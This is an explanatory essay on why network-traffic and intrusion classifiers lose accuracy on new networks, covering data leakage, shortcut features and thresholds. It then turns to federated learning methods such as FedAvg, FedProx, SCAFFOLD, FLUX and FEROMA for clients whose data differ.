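A traffic classifier can lose most of its accuracy on another network, even though it only labels passing traffic and its mistakes, unlike a video player's choices, do not affect its next measurement. The data it receives and the way researchers split recorded traffic into training and test sets explain much of this loss.

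Some models take packets as input. A packet consists of headers, which routers need in plain text, and a payload, which is now usually encrypted. The headers contain the addresses of both machines, port numbers for the programs at either end, TCP's counters, and a time-to-live value that each router lowers by one. Other models take summaries of flows, which are series of packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol. These summaries resemble the insurer's connection records. In both kinds of input, some fields describe what happened during a connection, while others mainly reveal which machines took part and when.

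The identifying fields become shortcuts because of how researchers produce labelled traffic. They typically visit a known website or run a known attack tool, record the session, and give everything in it the same label. Any peculiarity of the session then predicts the label. For example, Linux commonly starts a packet's time-to-live at 64 and Windows at 128, so the value on arrival reveals the sender's operating system and distance. According to *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, different machines generated the benign and malicious traffic in the UNSW-NB15 dataset. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) found that the sender's time-to-live alone could distinguish a random attack from a random benign flow in that dataset 98.9% of the time.

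### Packets of one connection in both training and test data

Several research groups have adapted the methods behind language models to encrypted traffic. They pre-train a large neural network on unlabelled packets, often by hiding some bytes and training it to reconstruct them, and then fine-tune it on labelled examples. Reported accuracies reached 98%. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) re-examined five of these models. Its hardest task is to identify which of 120 websites a single packet belongs to. The dataset leaves out the opening packets of each connection, which can contain the site's name in plain text. Since well-encrypted bytes look random, it was unclear what the models could be learning from.

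The answer was in the test. Earlier studies of single packets had assigned each packet at random to the training or the test set, so most connections ended up in both. TCP numbers the bytes it sends with a 32-bit counter that starts at a random value, and acknowledges the bytes it receives with another. Packets of the same connection therefore have similar values on both counters. If a connection carries a megabyte in each direction, the chance that an unrelated one starts within a megabyte of it on both counters is

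(2 × 10⁶ / 2³²)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 5 million. A model that has seen one labelled packet of a connection can recognise the others and repeat the label. In use, every connection is new and the counters say nothing about the website.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test, keeping all packets of a flow on the same side of the split between training and test data. The table gives the percentage of packets assigned to the right website.

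| Model | Packets split at random | Flows kept whole | Flows kept whole, pre-trained part frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

For the right-hand column, the researchers froze the pre-trained network and trained only a small classifier on its output, to test whether pre-training had produced a useful description of the traffic. They pre-trained their own model, Pcap-Encoder, to answer questions about header fields, such as whether a packet's checksum is correct.

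The two splits also divided the data in different proportions, so the table does not isolate the leak's effect. Further experiments on ET-BERT come closer to isolating it. When the researchers randomised the counters and timestamps in the test packets only, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they removed these fields from the training packets as well, the model learned other patterns and reached 52.2%. When they replaced the pre-trained weights with random numbers before fine-tuning on the original, leaky split, accuracy was 97.1%, so pre-training had contributed almost nothing to the score on that split.

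### What the corrected scores owe to addresses

Pcap-Encoder's 71% needs the same scrutiny, because the model relied heavily on IP addresses in the website task. Deleting them reduced its macro-F1 from 63.7% to 13.0%, while deleting the encrypted payloads left it at 63.6%. Ordinary ensembles of decision trees, given hand-picked header fields, scored higher, at 78.0% to 82.4%, but fell to about 40% without addresses. They were also much faster than the pre-trained models, the slowest of which took up to about 2,000 times as long as a random forest to classify the same packets.

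A firewall can legitimately use an address as evidence of which website a packet belongs to, but large sites often serve visitors in different places from different addresses, and sites also change hosts. Keeping each flow entirely within the training or test set does not test whether a classifier can handle these changes, because both sets still come from the same recordings. Zhao and colleagues mention stricter splits by session, client, location or time but did not run them, so their corrected scores probably still overstate performance on an unfamiliar network.

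The single-packet task also put four of the five published models at a disadvantage, because they were designed to read flows and the researchers had to feed them copies of the same packet. When the researchers instead used flows of at least five packets and fine-tuned all the weights, netFound identified the website in 90.8% of cases and the other four models did so in 55.3% to 78.3%. None of the five exceeded 60.0% on another task, identifying which of 16 applications produced a flow. Some of these models can evidently learn real patterns from sizes and timing, but much less than the 98% result suggested.

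### Four small detectors on two other networks

Intrusion detection allows a harder test because several institutions have published labelled traffic from their own networks. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* trained four detectors on one dataset, Edge-IIoTset, each under 8 kilobytes and small enough for cheap industrial hardware. It then tested them unchanged on Gotham, which covers 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed. Both test datasets kept their natural share of attacks, 10.6% of records in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL. The table gives F1 for the attack class, and its bottom row gives, for comparison, the score of a device that raises an alarm for every record.

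| Detector | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | WUSTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |
| Constant alarm | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On WUSTL, no detector did better than flagging every record as an attack. The decision tree's alarms barely distinguished attacks from benign records on either network. Its reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it flagged about 57% of attacks and 56% of benign records on Gotham, and 98% of attacks and about 99% of benign records on WUSTL.

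Detectors can use port numbers as a shortcut to identify a particular recording. To prevent this, the researchers replaced each number with one of four categories: none, well-known (below 1,024), registered, or dynamic (from 49,152). The detectors had only sixteen yes-or-no features, which covered port categories, protocols and TCP flags. Five port-category features still accounted for 83% of the decision tree's reliance on its inputs, as measured by SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The most influential was the absence of a destination port. It occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic in the source dataset, Edge-IIoTset, but in only 0.42% and 0.09% in the two target datasets, Gotham and WUSTL. The paper concludes that grouping the ports moved the shortcut to the categories instead of removing it.

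This explains missed attacks better than false alarms. A detector should miss attacks when their main sign is absent, and the tree did miss 43% of Gotham's. On WUSTL, however, it raised an alarm for nearly everything. Other port categories may have made ordinary traffic there look malicious. The TCP flags may have done the same, because WUSTL does not record them and the researchers filled them in with zeros. Comparing how often a feature occurs cannot distinguish between these possible explanations.

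The paper also compares samples with natural class shares to samples it calls balanced. On WUSTL, F1 was between 0.39 and 0.53 in the balanced sample and between 0.09 and 0.13 in the natural one, mainly because attacks are rarer there, which lowers precision. On Gotham, the scores barely differed. As a result, Gotham looked harder than WUSTL in the balanced samples but easier in the natural ones.

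However, the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that attacks made up about 10% of the "balanced" Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL one. The Gotham sample was hardly more balanced than the natural data, and the reversal largely reflects the different attack shares. The recurrent network caught 61% of attacks on Gotham and flagged 34% of benign records, so its F1 score would be about 0.63 in a sample with equal numbers of each, compared with 0.275 in the table. F1 scores from different networks are hard to compare unless the share of attacks is the same.

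### Lost rankings, misplaced thresholds and new attacks

Most detectors give each record a score s and raise an alarm when s exceeds a threshold t. Two measures describe different parts of this process:

detection rate = Pr[s(attack) > t]

AUC = Pr[s(attack) > s(benign)]

where the AUC compares a random attack with a random benign record and counts ties as half. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Suppose a detector gives attacks scores around 0.9 and benign traffic scores around 0.1 at home. On another network the scores shrink to 0.3 and 0.03. The ranking is as good as before, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector catches nothing.

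Bouke and colleagues observed a large change of this kind within a single dataset, CICIDS-2017, which covers five days. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on traffic from Monday to Thursday, froze it, and replayed Friday's 703,000 flows in order. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the days, the same kind of model had caught 99.8% of attacks. On Friday it caught 8%, although its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.86. Friday's attacks were mainly traffic floods and port scans, and the earlier days contained only partial examples of these. Most of Friday's attacks still scored higher than most benign flows, but below the threshold.

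Another threshold, calculated from the training data, came out at about 0.7, above the default of 0.5, so it could only catch fewer attacks. A lower threshold would have helped, but to set it an operator would have needed labelled traffic from Friday or a good guess at how common attacks were. In the busiest periods, attacks made up between 46% and 99% of flows.

Even a well-chosen threshold may not make a detector usable. If the scores of attacks and benign flows followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.86 could catch about a fifth of attacks with false alarms on 1% of benign flows, or about 60% with false alarms on 10%. Real scores may be distributed differently, but the calculation shows why a fairly high AUC may not be enough. In a related test on a sample of Friday's traffic, a random forest had a lower AUC, about 0.80, but caught 28% of attacks because more of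 their scores happened to exceed the threshold. The paper's breakdowns of Friday's results by attack type and by time conflict on whether the model mostly missed the floods or the scans, so the totals are more reliable than the details.

A different threshold is no help when the ranking itself is lost. Bouke and colleagues had designed features that estimate how irregular a flow is. For packet sizes with standard deviation σ, for example, they calculate

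h = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

on the theory that attack tools send more uniform packets than people do. A detector trained on these features alone in CICIDS-2017 had an AUC of 0.53 on CICIDS-2018 and caught 6% of attacks. The newer dataset is difficult anyway, since a detector trained on the same features there reached only 0.67. But the theory also failed to hold consistently. Attacks had higher average irregularity than benign traffic in CICIDS-2017 and lower in CICIDS-2018, so a rule learned from one could point the wrong way in the other.

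Small measurement errors can also worsen a detector's ranking. The researchers added random noise equal to 5% of each feature's standard deviation to the test data. On CICIDS-2017, the AUC of the detector that used only irregularity features fell from 0.996 to 0.811, and its detection rate fell from 98.6% to 52.1%. The equivalent detector for UNSW-NB15 still detected 86.6% of attacks.

To test detectors on new kinds of attack, Bouke and colleagues removed two families, Infiltration and Bot, from the training data. The detectors then caught none of the 159 flows from these families, whichever features they used. The detectors with conventional features still had a weighted F1, which averages the two classes according to their size, above 0.998. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.9987, because the test also contained 182,177 benign flows. One model still tended to rank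 attack flows above benign ones, with an AUC of 0.76, but a random forest trained on the same features had an AUC of 0.43, worse than guessing. These 159 flows, all but two of them from one family, are weak evidence about new attacks in general. A detector may well catch a new attack that resembles one in its training data.

### Removing the features that identify a network

If shortcuts cause much of the damage, deleting them before training should help. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* tried this in stages, with port numbers already removed, using a tree ensemble trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CIC-IDS2018. The datasets have identical columns, and the researchers gave both equal numbers of attack and benign flows, so differences in format or attack frequency could not explain the results.

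| Also removed | F1 on the home network | F1 on the other network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Time-to-live, packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| Time-to-live, packet lengths, server TCP flags, TCP window sizes | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The home score did not indicate which features to remove. The results in the middle row are worse than those in the top row. The researchers hypothesize that this is because packet lengths contain useful information about attacks as well as traces of the recording equipment, but they did not test this.

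The score of 0.812 is probably too high, because the final set of features was chosen by its performance on the other network. An insurer selling its detector to a manufacturer could choose features this way only if it had labelled traffic from the manufacturer. The detector also flagged 27% of benign flows, far too many for practical use. When it was trained on CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15 with the same features, F1 was 0.073 and it caught only 4% of attacks. One possible reason is that most attacks in CIC-IDS2018 involve large volumes of traffic, while those in UNSW-NB15 are quieter, and deleting features cannot make up for examples missing from the training data.

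### Labelling a sample on the new network

Labelled records from the new network address the problem more directly. The industrial study set aside half of its "balanced" Gotham sample and gave the four detectors between 1% and 25% of it. The recurrent network's F1 rose to 0.585 with 2,961 records, or 5%, but fell back to 0.429 with 14,805 records, or 25%. The decision tree improved only at 25%, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The feed-forward network's F1 rose only from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network's did not improve.

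The training procedures differed, so these results do not show which design adapts best. The researchers rebuilt the tree from all of the original data plus the new records. Five per cent of the Gotham pool made up little more than 1% of that mixture, which may be why small samples had no effect. They trained the neural networks further on the new records alone, at a tenth of the original learning rate. The old data therefore could not outweigh the new, but the networks could lose what they had learned from it. Chance may also explain part of the differences, since the convolutional network's F1 on Gotham had a standard deviation of 0.106 across five training runs from scratch without any Gotham data.

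Although these samples are small by computing standards, an analyst would need about 49 hours to label 2,961 records at one minute each. If a tenth of those records are attacks, the sample contains only about 300 attacks, possibly of just a few types.

### Language models as detectors

Language models have general knowledge about attacks that a small detector lacks, but using one as an ordinary classifier has not solved the problem. The comparison that removed features in stages also included RoBERTa, an older language model, fine-tuned on flow records written out as text. On the home network it matched the tree ensemble. On CIC-IDS2018 it scored 0.658, slightly below the 0.667 that a detector that always raises an alarm would get in a balanced test, and it flagged 38,780 of 50,000 benign flows. It was also thousands of times slower. The researchers trained it only once in each direction,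 so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

*NetAgent* uses a language model to investigate traffic instead of labelling it in one step. One component selects what to examine, another plans the analysis, and a third writes and runs code using a library of 157 tools. The system also looks up rules about attacks, for example that long connections with small packets and long pauses may indicate cryptocurrency mining. In the test mentioned earlier, conventional detectors trained on UNSW-NB15 scored at most 3.04% F1 on CIC-IDS2017, while NetAgent scored 90.04%.

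The evidence for this gap comes from one task in one direction, and NetAgent's own developers reported the figures. The conventional detectors' scores may reflect their inputs as much as their design. In the feature-removal experiment, which used the same training network and a later dataset from the same Canadian institute, one tree ensemble scored from 0.03 to 0.81 depending on which columns it received. A fairer comparison would include a similar audit of the conventional detectors' features, done without labels from the test network.

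CIC-IDS2017 may also have been partly familiar to NetAgent. Its developers took the tools and rules from more than 50 published systems and, where possible, checked each tool by reproducing its published results on the same datasets. CIC-IDS2017 is among the most widely used datasets in the field, and the comparison is fair only if neither the rules nor the trained classifiers among the tools were tuned on it. The classifiers strongly affect NetAgent's performance on this dataset. In a separate experiment, removing the attack rules lowered F1 by 5.39 points when classifiers were available and by 68.94 points when they were not. GPT-5.5, the language model that runs the system, may also have been trained on text about the dataset. Testing on traffic recorded after the developers had fixed the model, tools and rules would avoid these doubts.

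In another test, the developers mixed the CIC-IDS2017 traffic with five times as much traffic from a Japanese backbone link. The best conventional detectors lost about 75 points of F1, while NetAgent lost 4.85. This mix is closer to real use, but the developers counted all of the added traffic as benign. Backbone links usually carry some scans and other attacks, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

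NetAgent's tools and how it coordinates them appear to matter more than the language model's general knowledge. When the developers simply asked five language models to examine 1,000 connections from a banking trojan to its controllers, none identified more than three. NetAgent is too slow to inspect live traffic because each investigation requires repeated calls to the language model. Its developers suggest turning its confirmed findings into rules that existing detectors and firewalls can apply in real time.

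## What happens when one model is trained across many unlike devices?

A detector trained on several networks would encounter more kinds of traffic than the insurer's did, just as the copy of Mowgli trained on both sets of logs coped with both kinds of connection. But companies rarely hand over their traffic records, and a phone's most useful data include everything its owner types. In federated learning, the participating devices or organisations, known as clients, keep their data and send only updates to a shared model. Clients differ in their data, processors, batteries and connections, which affects what the shared model learns and whose data it learns from.

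### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. A server holds the current model, which is a list of numbers w, and repeats the following round:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them w.
2. Each chosen client k trains the model on its own data, usually in several passes, and arrives at w_k.
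3. The clients return their results.
4. The server averages them, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of examples n_k:

w ← Σ (n_k / n) w_k

where n is the total number of examples held by the chosen clients. The aim is to minimise the same weighted average of the clients' losses, f(w) = Σ (n_k / n) F_k(w). A client trains by gradient descent. At each step it subtracts η times the slope of its own loss F_k from w, where η is the step size.

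If every client took part and made just one step on all of its data, averaging their models would give exactly the same model as one step on the pooled data. Training would then take many rounds, and communication is the main constraint. Phones usually take part only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and McMahan and colleagues expected each to join only a few rounds a day. In their experiments, taking several local steps per round reduced the number of rounds needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

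Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a very bad model. In one experiment, two digit recognisers were trained on different sets of 600 images. When they started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either of them. FedAvg gets this advantage by giving all clients the same starting point in every round. However, the two sets of images were random samples from one collection, unlike the data on two people's phones.

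### How local steps bias the average

Take two clients with equal weight and a model that consists of a single number. Their losses are

F₁(w) = ½w² and F₂(w) = ½ · 9(w − 10)²

Client 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client 2's at w = 10. Client 2's loss rises nine times as steeply, so the joint optimum is closer to 10. The slopes of the two losses are w and 9(w − 10), which cancel at w = 9.

With a step size of 0.1, each local step multiplies client 1's distance from 0 by 0.9 and client 2's distance from 10 by 0.1. After H steps from a shared start w, client 1 is at 0.9^H w and client 2 is at 10 + 0.1^H (w − 10). Training settles where the average of these two numbers equals w, which is at

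w = 10(1 − 0.1^H) / [(1 − 0.9^H) + (1 − 0.1^H)]

| Local steps per round | Model settles at | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.00 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 8.39 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 44.2 |
| Very many | 5.00 | 62.5 |

Client 2 covers 90% of the distance to its own optimum in one step, so further steps hardly change its result. Client 1 moves slowly, and each extra step brings it closer to 0. With very many steps, each client reports its own optimum. The server then averages 0 and 10, ignoring that client 2's loss grows nine times as fast as client 1's with squared distance from the optimum.

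Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this effect client drift, which is unrelated to drift in the data. They prove that client drift can slow FedAvg even when every client takes part in every round and computes its slopes exactly. Smaller steps reduce the bias but require more rounds. With a step size of 0.01 and five local steps, the model in the example settles at 8.85 instead of 7.09, but each round removes only 21% of the remaining distance instead of 70%.

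### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed, discourages clients from moving far from the server's model. Client k minimises

F_k(w) + (μ/2) |w − w_server|²

The added penalty is called a proximal term, and a larger μ makes it stronger. If both clients in the example minimise this expression fully, the model settles at 90(1 + μ) / (18 + 10μ).

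| μ | Model settles at | Rounds to cover 99% of the way there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 6.43 | 4 |
| 10 | 8.39 | 14 |
| 100 | 8.93 | 98 |

FedProx therefore reduces the bias but needs more rounds, and it never quite reaches 9. It also depends on someone choosing a suitable μ without seeing the clients' data. Li and colleagues report that its test accuracy averaged 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg's in highly heterogeneous settings. FedProx also treats slow devices differently from FedAvg, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. For clients with very similar optima, Karimireddy and colleagues found that FedProx's theoretical guarantees were no better than FedAvg's.

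SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step instead of restricting its length. Each client stores an estimate c_k of its own slope, the server stores the average c of these estimates, and the local step becomes

w ← w − η [slope of F_k at w − c_k + c]

The correction subtracts the client's stored slope estimate and adds c, the average of all clients' estimates. At the joint optimum of 9, the slopes are 9 for client 1 and −9 for client 2. Once the stored estimates reach these values, c is zero and the corrected slopes are w − 9 and 9(w − 9). Both clients then move towards 9, however many local steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) also describes the ideal correction as the one that sends all clients towards the same optimum.

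The clients have to learn these estimates during training. In the variant Karimireddy and colleagues used in their experiments, a client sets c_k to the average slope over its latest local steps. If the model in the example starts at w = 0 with all estimates at zero and takes five local steps per round, it moves to 5.0, 8.0, 9.1, 9.3, 9.2, 9.1 and 9.0.

SCAFFOLD relies on the same clients taking part repeatedly. Its convergence guarantee includes a term N/S, the number of clients divided by the number sampled in each round. With a million phones and a hundred sampled per round, that is 10,000 rounds, about as long as it takes to sample each phone once. A phone that joins once never uses the estimate it stored, and one that returns after months has an estimate computed on a very different model. Each message also contains a correction as large as the model, which doubles the traffic that FedAvg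 was designed to reduce.

### When no single model suits everyone

Suppose SCAFFOLD brings the model to 9. Client 2's loss is then 4.5 and client 1's is 40.5. At FedAvg's biased answer of 5, client 1's loss would have been only 12.5. The joint optimum minimises the average loss but does not resolve the disagreement between the clients. Under a concept shift, such as the one between the insurer and the manufacturer over night-time uploads, any single model whose only input is the upload will be wrong for one of them.

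Personalised methods give each client a model of its own. Some train a shared model first and then fine-tune it on each client's data. Others share most of the neural network but let each client train its own final layers. Still others have the client minimise

F_k(v) + (λ/2) |v − w|²

where w is the shared model and v the client's own. This resembles FedProx, but the client keeps v for its own use. With w = 9 and λ = 1, client 1 gets 4.5 and client 2 gets 9.9, and client 1's loss falls from 40.5 to about 10.

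Personalised methods depend on each client having enough labelled data. Suppose a client estimates the typical value of a measurement from n examples with variance σ². Its own average has an expected squared error of σ²/n. A shared estimate, based on enough clients to make sampling error negligible, has a squared error of d² if it differs from this client's true value by d. The client does better on its own only when n exceeds σ²/d². With σ = 10 and d = 1, it needs more than 100 examples. A new client with no labels cannot personalise in this way.

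Clustered methods train one model per group of similar clients, so that members can learn from each other's data without averaging away the differences between groups. In a common version, the server sends several models to every client, and each client joins the group whose model has the lowest loss on its data. Sending several models multiplies the traffic, and the operator usually has to guess the number of groups in advance. *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons the groups can also be wrong. If the server sorts clients by accuracy, it can group clients that have the same score but make different mistakes. If it sorts them by their models' parameters, two networks that compute the same function can look unrelated because their internal units are in a different order.

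### Devices that drop out

All these methods can learn only from the clients that respond. Li and colleagues note that production systems commonly drop devices that do not finish local training within a time limit. Suppose slow phones hold a fifth of the data, and 30% of them finish in time, compared with 95% of fast phones. Slow phones then supply 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76), or about 7%, of the data behind the average. This smaller share matters if the owners of slow phones write differently from other users or live in places with poor coverage.

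In the two-client example, suppose client 2 rarely finishes and so supplies only a tenth of the updates. Even with one local step per round, the model then hovers around the point where 0.9w + 0.1 × 9(w − 10) = 0, which is w = 5. More rounds do not help, because the server is minimising the wrong average. SCAFFOLD can partly correct this bias because c still includes an absent client's stored estimate, but only if the client returns often enough to keep that estimate up to date.

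A phone's availability for training can be related to the data it holds, even when all phones are equally fast. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different times. Training during the American night would therefore include little British English.

FedProx accepts unfinished work from slow clients instead of discarding it. Their data stays in training but has less influence, because a client that completes one of five small steps moves the average only about a fifth as far as one that completes all five. Li and colleagues warn that simply adding these partial results can increase the differences between clients, which is one reason they include the proximal term. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), a review, observes that FedProx still works in synchronised rounds and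 assumes reliable links to the server. A phone that is offline during a round therefore contributes nothing to it.

The server can instead give more weight to groups that often drop out, by dividing each update by its group's probability of finishing. In the phone example, this would restore the slow phones to a fifth of the total. The method works only if the server knows these probabilities and the slow phones that finish resemble those that do not. The average also becomes noisier because it relies on fewer phones. Weighting cannot make up for devices that never finish, such as those with too little memory to train the model.

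### Wrong labels and unusual updates

Federated learning often takes its labels from what people do. The next word a user types is the label for a text predictor, and a deleted photo is labelled unwanted. Typing errors and accidental deletions therefore become label noise, and the server cannot inspect the examples because they stay on the phone. Random mistakes at a uniform rate mostly slow learning down, but a client with a broken sensor or a mistaken labelling rule pulls the model in a consistent direction. McMahan and colleagues list corrupted updates among the practical problems their algorithm does not address.

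An obvious defence is to discard updates that differ greatly from the rest, or to take the median of the updates instead of their mean. Suppose nine clients have client 1's loss and a tenth has client 2's. With equal weights, the joint optimum is 5. With one local step from there, nine clients send a change of −0.5 and the tenth sends +4.5. The mean is zero, so the model stays at the optimum. A filter removes the +4.5, and the model moves towards 0. By the time it gets there, the loss of each of the nine clients has fallen from 12.5 to 0, the tenth client's has risen from 112.5 to 450, and the average loss has doubled.

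Now suppose the tenth client has the same kind of data as the others, but a faulty sensor has corrupted its labels. It still sends +4.5, but the right answer is now 0, so the filter helps. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule based on those numbers alone can be right in both. The server needs other evidence, such as a diagnosis of the sensor or a few of the client's examples with checked labels. Agreement among several unusual clients suggests a genuine minority if errors are independent, but a faulty software update can give a thousand devices the same error.

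Grouping clients is a more cautious approach than filtering them out. FLUX, a clustered method by Fenoglio and colleagues, puts any client that resembles no other in its own group. A client with wrong labels then harms only its own model. Clients with rare but valid data stay in the system, though their models don't benefit from other clients' data.

### Matching clients by their data

FLUX groups clients by a statistical description of their data. Each client passes its examples through a shared neural network and compresses the output to ten numbers per example. It then calculates the mean and spread of each number, across all its examples and within each class. With ten classes, the description has 220 numbers, far fewer than the model has parameters. The server groups similar descriptions with an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and determines how many there are. It then runs FedAvg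 within each group.

A new client without labels cannot calculate the figures for each class. It sends only the 20 figures that describe its inputs and receives the model of the group whose inputs are closest to its own. This works when differences in the inputs show which model the client needs. It fails when two groups have the same inputs but different labels, just as no label-free monitor could detect Monday's new rule about remote logins. Fenoglio and colleagues call this case "unsolvable without access to labels" and leave it out of their tests with new clients.

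The researchers compared FLUX with ten other methods on six image collections. In four of the collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects), they introduced differences between clients at eight levels of severity. Some clients received rotated or coloured images, some received only a few classes, and some had labels swapped. The other two collections are CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and Office-Home, a set of pictures of objects from four sources.

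FLUX forms its groups once, so it does not follow clients whose data change. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, removed this limit with a method called FEROMA. Each client describes its data again in every round, with a little random noise added for privacy. The server compares this description with those that all clients sent in the previous round. If D_kj is the distance between client k's current description and client j's previous one, client k starts the round from a mixture of the previous models with weights

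exp(−D_kj) / Σ_i exp(−D_ki)

With three previous clients at distances of 0.5, 1 and 4, the weights are 61%, 37% and 2%. If the server ignores weights below 10%, the closer two get 62% and 38%. So the groups form again in every round. A factory that switches to a different product can start from the models of factories that were already making it, instead of retraining its own. If no previous description is similar enough, the server uses the average of all models.

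The tests of FEROMA used the same six image collections and ten competing methods. Each client's data changed every four rounds, every two rounds or every round. In the table, "best rival" means the best of the nine competing methods other than FedAvg. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for CheXpert, where they are AUC × 100.

| Dataset | FedAvg, new clients | Best rival, new clients | FLUX, new clients | FedAvg, drifting data | Best rival, drifting data | FEROMA, drifting data |
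| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 85.6 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 71.8 | 76.6 | 90.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68.8 | 69.4 | 81.2 | 63.7 | 65.6 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.0 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
| CheXpert | 56.1 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 59.1 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| Office-Home | 37.1 | 37.9 | 39.2 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

FLUX's largest reported gain is 23 percentage points, but its average advantage over the best rival for new clients ranges from 1.3 to 14.6 points. For clients that had taken part in training and could keep their own models, the personalised method APFL outperformed FLUX on five of the six datasets, by 2.5 to 6.1 points. FLUX is therefore most useful for new clients, as one would expect of a method that needs no labels from them.

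FLUX was weak at counting the groups. At the strongest level of label swapping on MNIST, it reached 70.0% accuracy for clients that had taken part in training. A version given the true number of groups reached 93.9%, about the same as APFL, while FedAvg reached 39.4%. In practice there may be no true number, since clients can differ by degrees.

The swapped labels also show how hard it is to tell a minority's labeling convention from an error. In one of these tests, a client labels every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1. The researchers count this as a legitimate difference in meaning and reward methods that reproduce it, although a careless annotator could have produced the same data.

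FEROMA's advantage in accuracy was between 8 and 14 points on the four collections with artificial differences, but only 0.1 and 0.3 points on CheXpert and Office-Home, well within the variation between runs. On those two datasets, the rival was FedDrift, a clustered method designed for changing data, and the reason to prefer FEROMA is that it needs less computation. FEROMA took about as long as FedAvg, whereas FedDrift needed so much computation that the researchers could not run it with 50 clients or more.

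FEROMA keeps only the models from the last training round. If no client met a particular condition in that round, a later client in that condition will receive a model trained for a different one, even if the condition occurred earlier in training. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues suggest saving models for rare conditions during training. They also found that a small labelled sample at the time of use substantially improved the choice of model for clients whose inputs look alike but whose labels differ.

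### Artificial differences and real ones

Researchers divide image collections artificially to vary one kind of difference at a time. *HERO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark for clients that must learn new classes over time without forgetting old ones. One setting controls how unevenly each class is spread across clients, and another controls how much task order differs between clients. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent. FedCBDR rehearses a balanced selection of old data, and TagFed is based on tracing tasks.

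| Method | Similar clients: average | Similar clients: weakest tenth | Unlike clients: average | Unlike clients: weakest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cooperation | 34.2 | 31.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| FedAvg | 37.4 | 34.5 | 22.7 | 13.2 |
| FedCBDR | 53.9 | 50.9 | 39.7 | 31.9 |
| TagFed | 50.7 | 47.9 | 42.8 | 35.9 |

FedCBDR was best when the clients were similar, and TagFed was best when they were not, so a ranking from one setting does not carry over to the other. With unlike clients, FedAvg did barely better than clients that trained alone, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The average also hid how badly some clients fared. FedAvg's weakest tenth was about 3 points below its average among similar clients and nearly 10 points below it among unlike ones. (Methods that weight the worst-off group during training aim at this gap.)

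HERO tests the two settings separately, which also shows how much harm each one causes. Across the methods on CIFAR-100, uneven data alone lowered the accuracy of the weakest tenth by 11.4 points, compared with 8.2 for a different task order alone. The different task order increased forgetting more, by 11.5 points compared with 8.8 for uneven data.

Real clients differ less neatly. A hospital may have older patients, a different scanner and different habits of diagnosis all at once, and its data may overlap heavily with its neighbours'. FEROMA's results on CheXpert and Office-Home suggest that a large advantage on rotated digits may shrink on less artificial data, but FLUX had its largest advantage on CheXpert. FLUX's CheXpert clients were not real hospitals, however. The researchers created them by dividing the X-rays by camera view, age and sex. Frontal and side views are easy to tell apart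 without labels, which may have made it easier to assign new clients to the right group. FedDrift trailed FLUX by 17 points on CheXpert in one paper and tied with FEROMA in the other, so the set-up matters at least as much as the dataset.

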